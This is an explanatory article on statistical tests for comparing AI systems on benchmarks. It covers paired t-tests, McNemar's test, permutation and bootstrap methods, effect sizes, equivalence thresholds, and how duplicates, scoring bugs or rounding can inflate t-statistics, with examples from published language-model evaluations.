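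When researchers report results by category, even a fairly large benchmark gives them small samples. FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, had around 300 problems in 23 categories when Bowyer and colleagues described it, and some categories had fewer than three problems.

For right-or-wrong scores, the accuracy of the t-test's normal approximation depends more on the number of items the systems disagree on than on the total number of items. Suppose that two systems disagree on only five of 1,000 items and the new system wins all five. The t-statistic is 2.24, with a p-value of 0.025. But if each system were equally likely to win each disagreement, the probability that one of them would win all five is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so the result is not significant at the 5% level.

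### McNemar's test

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) examined five tests for deciding which of two learning algorithms is more accurate. Two widely used tests gave so many false positives that Dietterich said researchers should never use them. One was the unpaired comparison of two proportions. The other was a paired t-test on the results of repeatedly splitting one dataset at random into training and test data. Those results are not independent because the splits share much of their data. For algorithms that researchers can run only once, Dietterich found that only McNemar's test had an acceptable rate of false positives.

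Quinn McNemar published the test in 1947. It applies to paired results with two possible values, such as right and wrong, and its null hypothesis is that the two systems have the same true accuracy. If so, a disagreement is equally likely to go either way. With b items that only the new system got right and c that only the baseline got right, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

In the running example, McNemar's statistic is (100 − 60)² / 160 = 10, which gives a p-value of about 0.0016. Its square root, 3.16, is the approximation to t from the previous section, so McNemar's test and the paired t-test are nearly equivalent for right-or-wrong scores on a large test. Dietterich's warning about t-tests on overlapping splits does not apply to a t-test on separate items.

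Some researchers subtract 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring it, to allow for counts being whole numbers. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this version, which would reduce the 10 to 9.5. With few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, does this when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

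The choice between a paired t-test and an exact test can change the p-value considerably. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the exact test with an invented example of 20 items, in which a new method fixes eight of the old method's errors and introduces one of its own, for a gain of 35 percentage points. A paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.015, while the exact test gives 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, or 0.039.

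The exact two-sided test can reach a p-value below 0.05 only with at least six disagreements. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared two models on German and English questions and did not test cases with fewer than five disagreements. In one German case it did test, a 14.3-point gap had a p-value of 0.39.

McNemar's test measures whether disagreements lean in one direction, not how many there are. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave the model Opus 5 the same 18 flawed items twice. The model rejected nine the first time and eight the second, and the p-value was 1. Seven of the 18 verdicts had changed, but accuracy was stable because four changed in one direction and three in the other. The study also reports a confidence interval for each paired difference in its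 main comparisons, which gives an estimate of the size of the difference that McNemar's test does not provide.

McNemar's test does not account for clustering. The robotics study pooled results from several tasks in one table to get a single p-value. Pooling them this way treats two trials of the same task as no more alike than trials of different tasks.

### Tests based on signs and ranks

Many evaluations use ratings instead of right-or-wrong scoring. *MAMELOSHNLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, used McNemar's test for right-or-wrong results and paired t-tests for continuous scores. Other researchers use the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, usually because their ratings are not normally distributed. These tests have different null hypotheses from the t-test, so switching to one of them can change the conclusion.

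The sign test counts how many items each system scored higher on and ignores the size of each difference. For right-or-wrong scores, it is identical to the exact McNemar's test. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs. It then compares the total rank of the items on which the new system won with the total for those on which it lost.

Suppose that judges rate two systems on 100 items. The new system does better by 1 point on 70 of them and worse by 5 points on the other 30, perhaps because it occasionally fails badly. On average it is 0.8 points worse:

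| Test | Null hypothesis | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The average difference is zero | New system significantly worse (t = −2.9) | 0.005 |
| Sign test | Each system is equally likely to win an item | New system significantly better (70 wins to 30) | 0.0001 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | The differences are symmetric around zero | No significant difference (rank totals of 2,485 and 2,565) | 0.9 |

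All of these calculations are valid. The t-test suits questions about average quality, and the sign test suits questions about which system usually gives the better answer. The Wilcoxon result is the hardest to explain, because the test gives larger differences more weight, but not in proportion to their size. For a claim about average scores based on many items, non-normal ratings alone are little reason to give up the t-test.

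### Permutation and bootstrap tests

A permutation test can keep the average difference as its statistic without relying on a normal approximation. If the two systems were interchangeable, swapping their scores on any item would make no difference, so a computer can generate results that might have occurred by chance:

1. For each item, toss a virtual coin and reverse the sign of the difference if it lands heads.
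2. Calculate the average of the 1,000 differences.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times or so.
4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

In the running example, reversing the sign of a tie changes nothing, so the test is equivalent to 160 coin tosses and gives a p-value of about 0.002. Strictly, its null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, as in the Wilcoxon test, but with many items it works well as a test of the average difference.

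The paired bootstrap simulates drawing a new test set. It picks 1,000 items at random from the original 1,000, with repeats allowed, keeps the two systems' scores on each item together, and calculates the average difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Here the interval would run from about 1.5 to 6.5 points, the same as the one from the formula. An interval that excludes zero corresponds to rejecting the hypothesis of no average difference.

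The bootstrap is most useful when the result is not a simple average, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. But the bootstrap resamples only the observed items. If two systems have identical results on all 20 items in a test, every resample will show a difference of zero, so the interval will have zero width, as it does with the formula. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 scores were also too narrow in small samples.

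### The Bayesian paired model

The model that did best in those simulations starts with a prior, a description of what is plausible before the test, and has no null hypothesis. Bowyer and colleagues treat every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each system and favour positive correlations between the two. The computer draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from this prior. It weights each combination by how probable the observed results would be if that combination were true, then redraws from the combinations in proportion to their weights. In the running example, the observed results are the counts of 560, 100, 60 and 280. The middle 95% of the redrawn differences in accuracy form a credible interval, and the share of redrawn combinations in which the new system is ahead estimates the probability that it is truly better.

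In the running example that probability is roughly 99.9%. People often mistake a p-value for this kind of probability, which depends on the prior. Before any data are collected, the prior used here implies that the two systems differ by 33 points on average, and it gives no weight to the possibility that they are exactly equal. That may be reasonable for two unrelated systems, but it poorly describes a laboratory that tries many small changes to one system, most of which do nothing. With large samples the prior has little effect on the interval, but a prior that gave substantial weight to exact equality could noticeably lower the probability that the new system is better.

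### Keeping the groups together

In their basic forms, all of these alternatives assume independent items. An analyst who runs a permutation test on 2,000 answers to 20 prompts will get a p-value that is far too small, just as with the t-test. Both the permutation test and the bootstrap should instead treat each cluster, here all the answers to one prompt, as a unit. In a permutation test, one coin toss should decide whether to flip the signs of all the differences in a cluster. A bootstrap should resample whole clusters, as *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does in its function for clustered data.

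Regression models are another option. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared ways of reducing bias in LLM judges on the same 400 items. Besides McNemar's tests, it used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates each method's effect while allowing items to differ in difficulty. Bowyer and colleagues also built a Bayesian model for clustered questions. In their simulations of a single model's accuracy, only the Bayesian method had the right coverage at every sample size, and intervals based on Miller's clustered standard error failed when there was little data.

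These versions correct for the clusters in the data but not for variation the evaluation never sampled, such as the effect of rewording the prompts or changing the judge. They also can't make up for having too few clusters. With the three tasks from StatABench, a permutation test has only eight possible combinations of signs. All three signs match in two of them, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.25, however many ratings the judge gives each report.

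## How does a t-statistic become very large?

The formula for t has three inputs: the average difference, the standard deviation of the differences and the number of items. Dividing the first by the second gives the standardised paired difference,

d_z = d̄ / s_d

which expresses the average difference in units of how much the differences vary from item to item. Since t = d̄ / (s_d / √n), it follows that

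t = d_z × √n

Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, rearranges this relation as d_z = t / √n, so a reader can calculate d_z from any paper that reports t and the number of pairs. In the running example, d_z is 0.04 / 0.398 = 0.10 and √n is 31.6, which gives the t of 3.2. A t ten times as large could come from a wider gap, differences that hardly vary, or more items.

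### Three ways to reach 32

| | Average difference | Standard deviation of differences | d_z | Items | t | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many right-or-wrong items | 4 points | 39.8 points | 0.10 | 100,000 | 31.8 | 3.75 to 4.25 points |
| Small, steady gap in ratings | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| Wide gap in ratings | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 2.8 to 3.2 |

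The first row is the running example with 100 times as many items and the same proportions. The new system wins 10,000 items, loses 6,000 and ties on 84,000. The gap between the systems is the same, but t is √100 = 10 times as large.

In the second row, judges rate both systems on a ten-point scale, and the new system leads by an average of 0.2 points. The ratings must allow decimals, perhaps because they are averages over several judges. With whole-number ratings and the same average lead, the differences would have a standard deviation of at least 0.4, so t could not exceed 15.8. Even with decimals, a standard deviation of 0.2 for the differences is very small. If each system's own ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between them must be 0.995. Two versions of the same system might correlate that closely, as might two systems with nearly identical outputs if the scoring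 gives one a small fixed bonus.

The gap in the third row is 15 times as large, but d_z and t are the same because the differences also vary 15 times as much. If the differences are normally distributed, the new system gets the higher rating on about 84% of items in both rating examples. In the first example, it wins on only 10% of items. A reader who knows only that t is 32 cannot tell these situations apart or judge whether the difference is large enough to matter.

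When items are scored right or wrong, t can be very large only if the test has a great many items or the gap between the systems is very wide. On 1,000 items, a 4-point gap cannot give a t above 6.5, even if the new system gets right every item the baseline gets right. A t of 32 would require a gap of at least 50 points.

### Two published examples

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of dividing up a language model's internal activity to study how the model stores facts. The units compared included single neurons and "features", which are patterns of activity that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts. One score was the fall in the probability of the right answer when the researchers switched off the units most active for a fact. Their largest paired t-statistic was 466, for a comparison of features with random directions in the model's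 activity.

The paper gives Cohen's d next to each t. In the comparisons on the full dataset, t is always about 122 times d, so there were about 122², or 15,000, pairs. In another set of comparisons the ratio is about 22, which implies 500 pairs. Two results with nearly the same t show how much this matters:

| Comparison | t | d | Implied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on answers of features from two places in the model Gemma 2 9B | 35.27 | 0.29 | about 15,000 |
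| Activity of features in Gemma 2 2B when 100% or 80% of the input facts were of the relevant kinds | 35.94 | 1.61 | about 500 |

The first comparison would have had a t of about 6.5 with 500 pairs, and the second would have had a t of nearly 200 with 15,000. Chen and colleagues report d for this reason, noting that p-values may not reflect practical significance in large samples.

The 15,000 pairs are probably not independent either. The facts come from a dataset with about 40 kinds of relation, such as a place's official language or a person's employer, so each relation has nearly 400 facts. If the differences within a relation had a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect would be about 40, and the t of 35 would fall to between 5 and 6.

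In a second example, on writing style, Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*, asked GPT-4-Turbo to answer 24,114 posts from mental health forums on Reddit. They averaged the human replies to each post, which gave one pair per post. GPT-4-Turbo's replies averaged 160 words and the human replies 77, a difference of 83 words with a t of 69. Since √24,114 is 155, d_z is 69/155 = 0.45. The standard deviation of the differences is therefore 83/0.45, or about 186 words. With 100 posts, the same d_z would have given a t of 4.5.

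The paper reports a d of 0.63 for this comparison, about √2 times the d_z of 0.45. Lakens warns that researchers use the name "Cohen's d" for several different calculations. A common version divides the mean difference by the typical standard deviation of each group's scores, which gives √2 times d_z when the two groups' scores are uncorrelated. The ratio therefore suggests that the lengths of the AI and human replies to a post were almost unrelated. If so, pairing barely increased t, which was large mostly because of the number of posts.

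With that many posts, any d_z above 0.013 is significant. Tentative words such as "maybe" made up 2.9% of GPT-4-Turbo's words and 2.8% of the humans', and even this small difference was significant, with a t of 2.7. Saha and colleagues sensibly focus on differences with a d above 0.20.

### Large values that come from the data file

Duplicate items can make t very large without any change in how well the systems perform. Suppose the file contains 100 copies of each of the 1,000 items in the running example. It then has 100,000 rows, with 10,000 wins and 6,000 losses, and t is 31.8. These counts match the first row of the table of three cases, so the summary statistics don't reveal the copying. In general, including k copies of every item multiplies t by about √k. Near-copies, such as the same problem with different names, have a similar effect if the systems treat them alike.

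A formatting difference can have an even larger effect. Suppose the scoring program accepts only a bare number, and the baseline always puts its answer in a sentence. The program marks all the baseline's answers wrong, including the 620 that are right. The new system now appears to lead by 66 points, and t is about 44. This kind of fault affects every item in the same way, so it adds to the average difference without adding the random variation that would keep t down.

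In the extreme case, the difference is the same on every item, such as when a scoring rule always gives the new system exactly 0.1 more. The standard deviation of the differences is then zero and t is undefined. Software may still print a number because computers store most decimals inexactly. The computed values of 0.8 − 0.7 and 0.3 − 0.2, for example, differ at about the sixteenth decimal place. This makes the computed standard deviation tiny instead of zero, and t can exceed 10¹⁵.

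Rounding errors of this kind affected *ZenBrain* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents. It averaged three scores for each query, and rounding turned some exact ties into tiny differences, which then entered a Wilcoxon test as if they were real. The p-values in its table now come from exact averages. A plot of the differences, or a list of the most common values, would reveal most of these problems.

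### What a t of 32 establishes

If the items are independent draws from the population of interest and the scores are correct, a t of 32 is very strong evidence on three points.

The sign of the average difference is all but certain. The new system has the higher true average on this score.

A very large t also means that the size of the difference is known precisely. The 95% interval extends 1.96/t of the difference either way, which is about 6% when t is 32 and about 61% when t is 3.2. This percentage depends only on t, so it is the same for a difference of 0.2 rating points as for a difference of 3 if t is the same.

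Finally, a rerun of the same procedure with as many fresh items would almost surely favour the same system. The difference between two independent averages has a standard error √2 times that of either one, so with a t-statistic of 32, the result would reverse only if the two averages differed by at least 32/√2, or over 22, of these larger standard errors. In the running example the threshold is only 2.25, so the chance of a reversal is about 1 in 80 if nothing else is known about the systems.

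A smaller rerun may not agree with the original result, and d_z matters more than t in determining how likely it is to agree. If the true difference matches the first row of the table of three cases, where d_z is 0.10, the baseline would come out ahead in about one in eight reruns with 100 items. If d_z is 1, ten items would be enough to get the sign of the difference right more than 99.9% of the time.

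Results with a t of around 3 are much less secure. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) used 30 documents to compare ways of having a language model review work for errors. In the first run, the paper's preferred method beat three alternatives, with t-statistics of 2.8, 3.1 and 3.9. The first two results did not hold across repeated runs.

### Reading a p-value of 10⁻²⁰⁰

Statistical software will convert a t of 32 into a p-value, but the answer depends enormously on the method. For the two rating examples, with 1,000 items and a t of 31.6:

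| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution | about 10⁻²¹⁹ |
| Gosset's t distribution | about 10⁻¹⁵² |
| Sign test, if the new system wins 841 of the 1,000 items | about 10⁻¹¹² |

The results of the first two methods differ here by a factor of 10⁶⁷, although the methods are supposed to be interchangeable in large samples and nearly are when t is 2.

The central limit theorem concerns absolute error. It might guarantee that a calculated probability is within 0.01 of the true one, which is fine for a p-value of 0.3 but useless for one of 10⁻²⁰⁰. In the far tail, the relative error matters, which is the error as a fraction of the true probability. *Cramér type moderate deviation theorems for self-normalized processes* (2014) describes a general result for t-type statistics whose data have a finite third moment, meaning that the average cubed size of the values is finite. The relative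 error vanishes in large samples only for values of t that grow more slowly than the sixth root of the sample size n. The sixth root is 3.2 for n = 1,000 and 6.8 for n = 100,000, and it reaches 32 only when n is about a billion.

In the simulations in *Saddlepoint approximation for Student's t-statistic with no moment conditions*, the normal approximation was also very good at the centre of the distribution but soon got worse towards the tail, even when the data were normal.

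A permutation test avoids the approximation, but the number of shuffles limits how small a p-value it can give. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a study of how language models handle invented languages, lists both a calculated p-value and a permutation p-value for each comparison. For one comparison, the calculated value is 2 × 10⁻²⁹ and the permutation value is "below 10⁻⁵", which is about as low as 100,000 random shuffles can go. Both values support the same conclusion.

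An exact test can also give a p-value that is far too small if its independence assumption is wrong. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) compared an AI system with human hearing specialists on simulated cases. Four raters made 115 paired judgements, of which 107 favoured the AI, five favoured the human and three were ties. A sign test gave a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. The paper describes this result as free of any distributional assumption, but the test does assume independent judgements, and the raters scored some of the same cases. No rater judged more than 31 pairs. If there were only 31 different cases, a one-sided test that counted each case once could not give a p-value below 1/2³¹, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That would still be very strong evidence that the AI scored higher, but counting cases more than once would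 have made the p-value at least ten billion times smaller.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A p-value is a probability on the assumption that the model of the data is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined this problem for estimates of catastrophic risk. If X is the event and A is the proposition that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

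A report's risk estimate of one in a billion is only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, a one in 1,000 chance that the catastrophe happens. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

The same formula applies to a test statistic. Let X be the event that two equally good systems produce a t of 32 or more. If one analysis in 1,000 contains a serious error, and one such error in 1,000 produces a t that large, P(X) is about one in a million. The 10⁻²¹⁹ probability of getting such a t from a sound analysis adds almost nothing to that. Both guessed error rates are low. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found flaws in roughly 11% of the statistical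 results, though most were rounding or copying errors.

Collecting more items would make the p-value of 10⁻²¹⁹ even smaller without changing the one-in-a-million probability. This is also why tiny p-values from experiments on extrasensory perception persuaded few scientists. An independent check can change that probability, such as having someone else rescore the outputs with separately written code.

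Evidence can become less convincing as it appears to grow stronger. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Too good to be true* for several kinds of evidence, including legal evidence and tests for prime numbers. In each case, a small chance of systemic failure limits how much confidence unanimous results can justify.

Suppose that in an evaluation, a truly better system would win 90% of items, a scoring bug would make it win all of them, and the chance of such a bug is 1 in 1,000. If the system wins the first 50 items, the probability of a bug rises to about 16%. After 100 straight wins it is 97%, whereas a single loss would have ruled out this bug.

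### What is "beyond doubt"?

Wang describes a z-score above 5 or below −5 as "beyond doubt". As a statement about average scores in a large, well-conducted test, this is reasonable. Its limits become clear when two scores disagree. *Comparative Study of Large Language Models on Chinese Film Script Continuation* (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Qwen-Max continue the same scripts, which gave 144 pairs:

| Score | Average difference (GPT-5.2 minus Qwen-Max) | t | d_z |
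|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (overlap with the wording of a reference text) | −0.012 | −5.12 | −0.43 |
| Overall score | +19.07 | +12.45 | +1.04 |

Both results pass Wang's threshold, but in opposite directions. They are compatible because a continuation can be better while sharing less wording with the original. Each result establishes a claim about one score beyond doubt, but neither establishes that GPT-5.2 is better at continuing film scripts.

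Chen and colleagues scored features by how well another language model could predict when each would be active. They compared features from the same two places in two sizes of Gemma 2 and got differences with opposite signs, with a t-statistic of 12.20 in the smaller model and −12.17 in the larger. Because d was only 0.10 in each direction, they reasonably describe the two kinds of feature as similar. If the differences were as correlated within relations as in the calculation above, neither t-statistic would reach 2 in absolute value.

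A large t also does not show that a score measures what its name suggests. In the Reddit study, a program that rates empathy gave GPT-4-Turbo's replies a higher average than the human ones, with a t of 69. But when a clinical psychologist on the team rated 100 AI replies for emotional attunement, the average was 1.82 out of 5. The psychologist did not rate human replies, so this does not show that they were more empathetic, but it is a reason to doubt that the program's scores measure what a distressed person would call empathy.

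A paired test of two runs is also limited as evidence about methods. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes testing whether two particular runs differ from testing whether the methods behind them differ over repeated runs. Wang's data include models trained by the same recipe with different random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the training data. On one of the two tests shown, these models differed significantly more often than the null hypothesis predicts.

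Testing on more items cannot solve this problem and makes it easier to overlook. Suppose retraining a model with a new seed shifts its true average by about 1 point either way. Two models trained with the same recipe would then typically differ by about 1.4 points. On 100,000 items, with the standard error of 0.126 points from the first of the three cases, t would be about 11, reflecting a real difference between the two trained models even though their recipe is the same.

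## Is a statistically certain difference large enough to matter?

With 100,000 items, the running example gives a t-statistic of 32, but this doesn't show whether a lead of 4 points is large. Researchers usually describe the size of a difference with an effect size, but there are several kinds, and they can give very different values for the same data.

### Three measures of size

The simplest effect size is the raw difference in the units of the score, such as 4 percentage points or 0.2 on a ten-point scale. Standardized effect sizes divide the raw difference by a standard deviation so that researchers can compare results from different scales. The measure d_z uses the standard deviation of the paired differences, while d_av uses the average of the standard deviations of the two systems' scores.

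The table below takes two rating examples from the previous section and adds an assumed spread for the scores:

| | Raw difference | Standard deviation of differences | Standard deviation of scores | d_z | d_av |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 4 points | 39.8 points | 48 points | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Small, steady gap in ratings | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| Wide gap in ratings | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

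The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. By those labels, the steady gap of 0.2 rating points is large if the analyst reports d_z and less than small if the analyst reports d_av. If both systems' scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of r, then

d_z = d_av / √(2(1 − r))

The two measures are equal when r is 0.5. In the second row r is about 0.99, which makes d_z 7.5 times as large as d_av. A trivial gap between two nearly identical systems can therefore produce a "large" d_z.

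*A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* (Caldwell and Vigotsky, 2020) describes d_z as a ratio of signal to noise, not a measure of magnitude. It compares two training programmes that both raise the average by 3.0 on a measure whose standard deviation before training was 6.05. That gain is half a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to the 69th percentile. But d_z is 11.62 for one programme, where everybody improved by almost the same amount, and 0.25 for the other, where the changes varied widely. Interpreting 11.62 as a magnitude would imply that the person in the middle had overtaken more than 99.99% of the group.

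d_z measures how consistent the changes are. If they are normally distributed, over 99% of people improve in the first programme and about 60% in the second. Changes in right-or-wrong scores are not normally distributed. In the running example, a normal distribution with a d_z of 0.10 would imply that the new system wins 54% of items, but it actually wins 10%.

d_z has no established benchmarks. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) suggests using either Cohen's original values for small, medium and large effects or those values divided by √2 (0.14, 0.35 and 0.57), and leaves the choice to the reader. Labels such as "small" and "large" are a poor guide to importance in any case. In the earlier guide to effect sizes, Lakens points out that a reliable reduction in suicide rates would have large consequences even with a d of only 0.1. Caldwell and Vigotsky recommend reporting effects in raw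 units wherever readers can understand them.

### Two published interpretations

Chen and colleagues, who compared ways of dividing up a language model's internal activity, write that values of Cohen's d from 0.38 to 3.81 confirm the "practical importance" of their improvements. The fixed ratio between t and d showed that these are values of d_z, but Chen and colleagues judge them by Cohen's benchmark of 0.8. The 3.81 comes from a comparison with random directions, which few researchers would choose as a method. The values ranged from 0.38 to 0.85 against the strongest alternative, an older technique called independent component analysis. Elsewhere in the paper d reaches 13.03, mainly because the differences varied so little.

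The raw differences are easier to interpret. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off the most active sparse autoencoder features reduced the probability of the right answer by about 78%, compared with roughly 60% for the older technique.

A separate experiment in the paper is better evidence of practical value. Chen and colleagues trained models on invented personal details, such as phone numbers, and then tried to erase them by editing the models. After edits based on features, the models failed to give the private detail about 80% of the time, compared with 65% after edits based on single neurons. When the researchers reworded the questions, the rates fell to about 70% for features and 25% for neurons. The feature edits also damaged the models' knowledge of other facts much less. An engineer could weigh these numbers against the extra work of training a sparse autoencoder, which the neuron method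 does not need.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, were more cautious about a significant result. They gave creativity tests to language models and to 102 people. One test was to think of creative uses for a common object, such as a fork, and a program scored each answer's originality by how far its meaning was from the object. The models averaged 0.711 and the people 0.696. The paper reports t(2094) = −3.4 for this difference, where 2,094 is the degrees of freedom, which grows with the sample size. The test is unpaired because no person corresponds to a particular model. The p-value is 0.001, but the effect size, which here compares the difference with the ordinary spread of scores, is only 0.1. Wenger and Kenett conclude that the two groups were roughly equal in originality.

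A gap of 0.015 on this scale is hard to interpret by itself, but it can be compared with a result from another experiment by the same researchers. Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised their average by 0.043, nearly three times the gap between models and people.

The description "roughly equal" is harder to defend for a test that asks for ten unrelated words. The models led by 0.801 to 0.753, with an effect size of 0.77, just below Cohen's threshold for a large effect. Yet the paper describes the effects on all its originality tests as relatively small.

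The paper's main finding is about variety, measured by how much respondents' answers differ from one another. On the object test, variety averaged 0.459 for models and 0.738 for people, with a t of 19.1 and an effect size of 2.2. This t is hard to trust because each respondent's answers enter many comparisons, but the difference is clearly large. The effect size is 22 times that of the originality result, while t is less than six times as large.

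### The dispute over testing against zero

Psychologists were arguing about significant but unimportant results long before language models existed. In 1967 Paul Meehl pointed out that physical theories usually predict a particular value, so more precise measurements make it harder for them to pass a test. Many psychological theories predict only that some difference exists, so larger samples make it easier for them to pass, whether or not they are true. Meehl cited data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school students, in which 91% of the associations between pairs of 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order and an interest in woodworking, were statistically significant.

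Meehl later called such real but uninteresting associations the "crud factor", a term explained in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. In 1994, Cohen called the hypothesis of exactly zero difference the "nil hypothesis" and argued that it is almost always false, so rejecting it is no great achievement. The American Statistical Association repeated the warning about large samples in 2016, but did not tell researchers to abandon p-values.

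The criticism applies fully to AI evaluations, because even two models trained by the same recipe will almost never have exactly the same true average.

The statistician Yoav Benjamini wrote in 2016 that the p-value is still "a first line of defence against being fooled by randomness". ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* quotes him and recommends significance tests as a coarse first filter, before any judgement about practical importance. It gives the example of GSM-Symbolic, a test of mathematical reasoning with 50 versions of a 100-question set. The paper introducing the test drew attention to how much each model's score varied between versions. One small Llama model's scores ranged from about 69% to 81%. But that model had scored 74% on the original 100 questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 82%, so chance alone could account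 for the variation.

Both sides have a good case, but for different sample sizes. ICLR Blogposts recommends its methods especially for evaluations of about 100 to 1,000 items, where chance produces many apparent differences. With 100,000 items, nearly all the differences that anyone might want to report will be significantly different from zero, so the test should use a value other than zero.

### Testing against a threshold

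The first step is to choose the smallest effect of interest, the smallest difference that would matter for the purpose at hand. If this is Δ, the only change to the formula is to subtract it from the average difference:

t = (d̄ − Δ) / (s_d / √n)

For the running example, with a lead of 4 points:

| Threshold (Δ) | t with 1,000 items | t with 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.2 | 31.8 |
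| 3 points | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| 5 points | −0.8 | −7.9 |

With 100,000 items, the data are very strong evidence that the true difference is more than 3 points and equally strong evidence that it is less than 5. With 1,000 items, they settle neither question. There are three common tests of this kind:

- A minimum-effect test tries to reject the hypothesis that the new system's lead is no larger than the threshold. With 100,000 items, the new system passes at 3 points and fails at 5.
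- An equivalence test tries to reject the hypothesis that the systems differ by at least the threshold in either direction. It consists of two one-sided tests, here against +5 and −5 points, and both have to be significant.
- A non-inferiority test tries to reject the hypothesis that the new system is worse by at least the threshold. It suits a buyer who would accept a slightly less accurate system at a much lower price.

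Significance tests can show both that a difference exists and that it is too small to matter. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes an experiment on fatigue that should leave people's moods unchanged. Two groups of 200 people have average mood ratings of 4.55 and 4.87, and the researchers regard any difference under half a point as negligible. Testing the difference against zero gives a t-statistic of −2.96, and testing it against −0.5 gives 1.67. Both results are significant, the second only just, so the groups' moods differ, but by less than half a point. With the same averages but only 15 people in each group, neither test is significant and the study is inconclusive.

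Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) combine these questions in a procedure called three-sided testing, which checks whether an effect is significantly below, within or above the range of negligible values. In the running example with 100,000 items, the result falls within a range of ±5 points but above a range of ±3 points.

A confidence interval lets readers compare the difference with the smallest one that would matter to them. The 95% interval for 100,000 items runs from 3.75 to 4.25 points, so a reader whose threshold is below 3.75 can conclude that the difference is large enough, and one whose threshold is above 4.25 can conclude that it is too small.

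Showing that a lead exceeds a minimum size can take a much larger sample than showing that it is not zero. If the true lead is 4 points and the variance is the same as in the running example, about 780 items give an 80% chance of showing that the lead is not zero. A one-sided test needs about 9,800 items to have the same chance of showing that the lead exceeds 3 points.

Thresholds are best set in raw units. A threshold set in d_z requires less improvement when the systems are more alike, and a buyer has no reason to want that. For example, a d_z of 0.2 equals 8 points in the running example, where the systems disagree on 16% of items, but 3.9 points for two systems with the same 4-point gap that disagree on only 4%.

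### Who sets the threshold?

In drug development, regulations often set the threshold and may, for example, treat differences of up to 20% as clinically irrelevant. The threshold can also be based on what patients report. For lower back pain rated on a 100-millimetre line, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a threshold of 9 millimetres, because that is the point at which patients say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal".

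Psychologists seldom have such standards. Lakens prefers thresholds based on theory or on costs and benefits, but suggests as a fallback the smallest effect that researchers can reliably detect with their resources. With 100 people in each of two groups, that is a d of about 0.4. Effects below this threshold are too small for those researchers to study, but they could still matter.

For AI systems, a buyer can often calculate a threshold. Suppose that the new system costs 10 cents more per question than the baseline, and each wrong answer costs $2 to put right. The new system is worth the extra money only if it avoids more than one error in every 20 questions:

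Δ = extra cost per question / cost of an error = 0.10 / 2 = 5 points

The new system's 4-point lead saves this buyer 8 cents per question, but the system costs 10 cents per question, so the lead would have to be 5 points to break even. The t of 32 only shows that the lead is above zero, which is no reason to buy the system. Testing the lead against 5 points gives a t of −7.9, strong evidence that the lead is too small to cover the cost and therefore a strong reason not to buy.

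If each error costs another buyer $200, the threshold is 0.05 points. The interval from the original 1,000 items, 1.5 to 6.5 points, is entirely above that, so those items are enough to justify the purchase. One buyer can therefore choose the new system with a t of 3.2, while another rejects it with a t of 32. Both calculations assume that the buyers' questions are like the test items. If they aren't, the gain on the benchmark may not carry over to real work.

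Whoever sets the threshold should do so before seeing the results. A developer who already knows that the lead is 4 points can easily find reasons why 3 points is the smallest difference that matters.

### What the average hides

The 4-point lead is the net result of gains on 10% of items and losses on 6%. If a company replaces the baseline with the new system, 60 of every 1,000 questions will go from a right answer to a wrong one. The two averages alone are compatible with losses on anything from 0% to 34% of items. Losses can matter more than gains of the same size, because people may have built procedures around the answers that used to be right.

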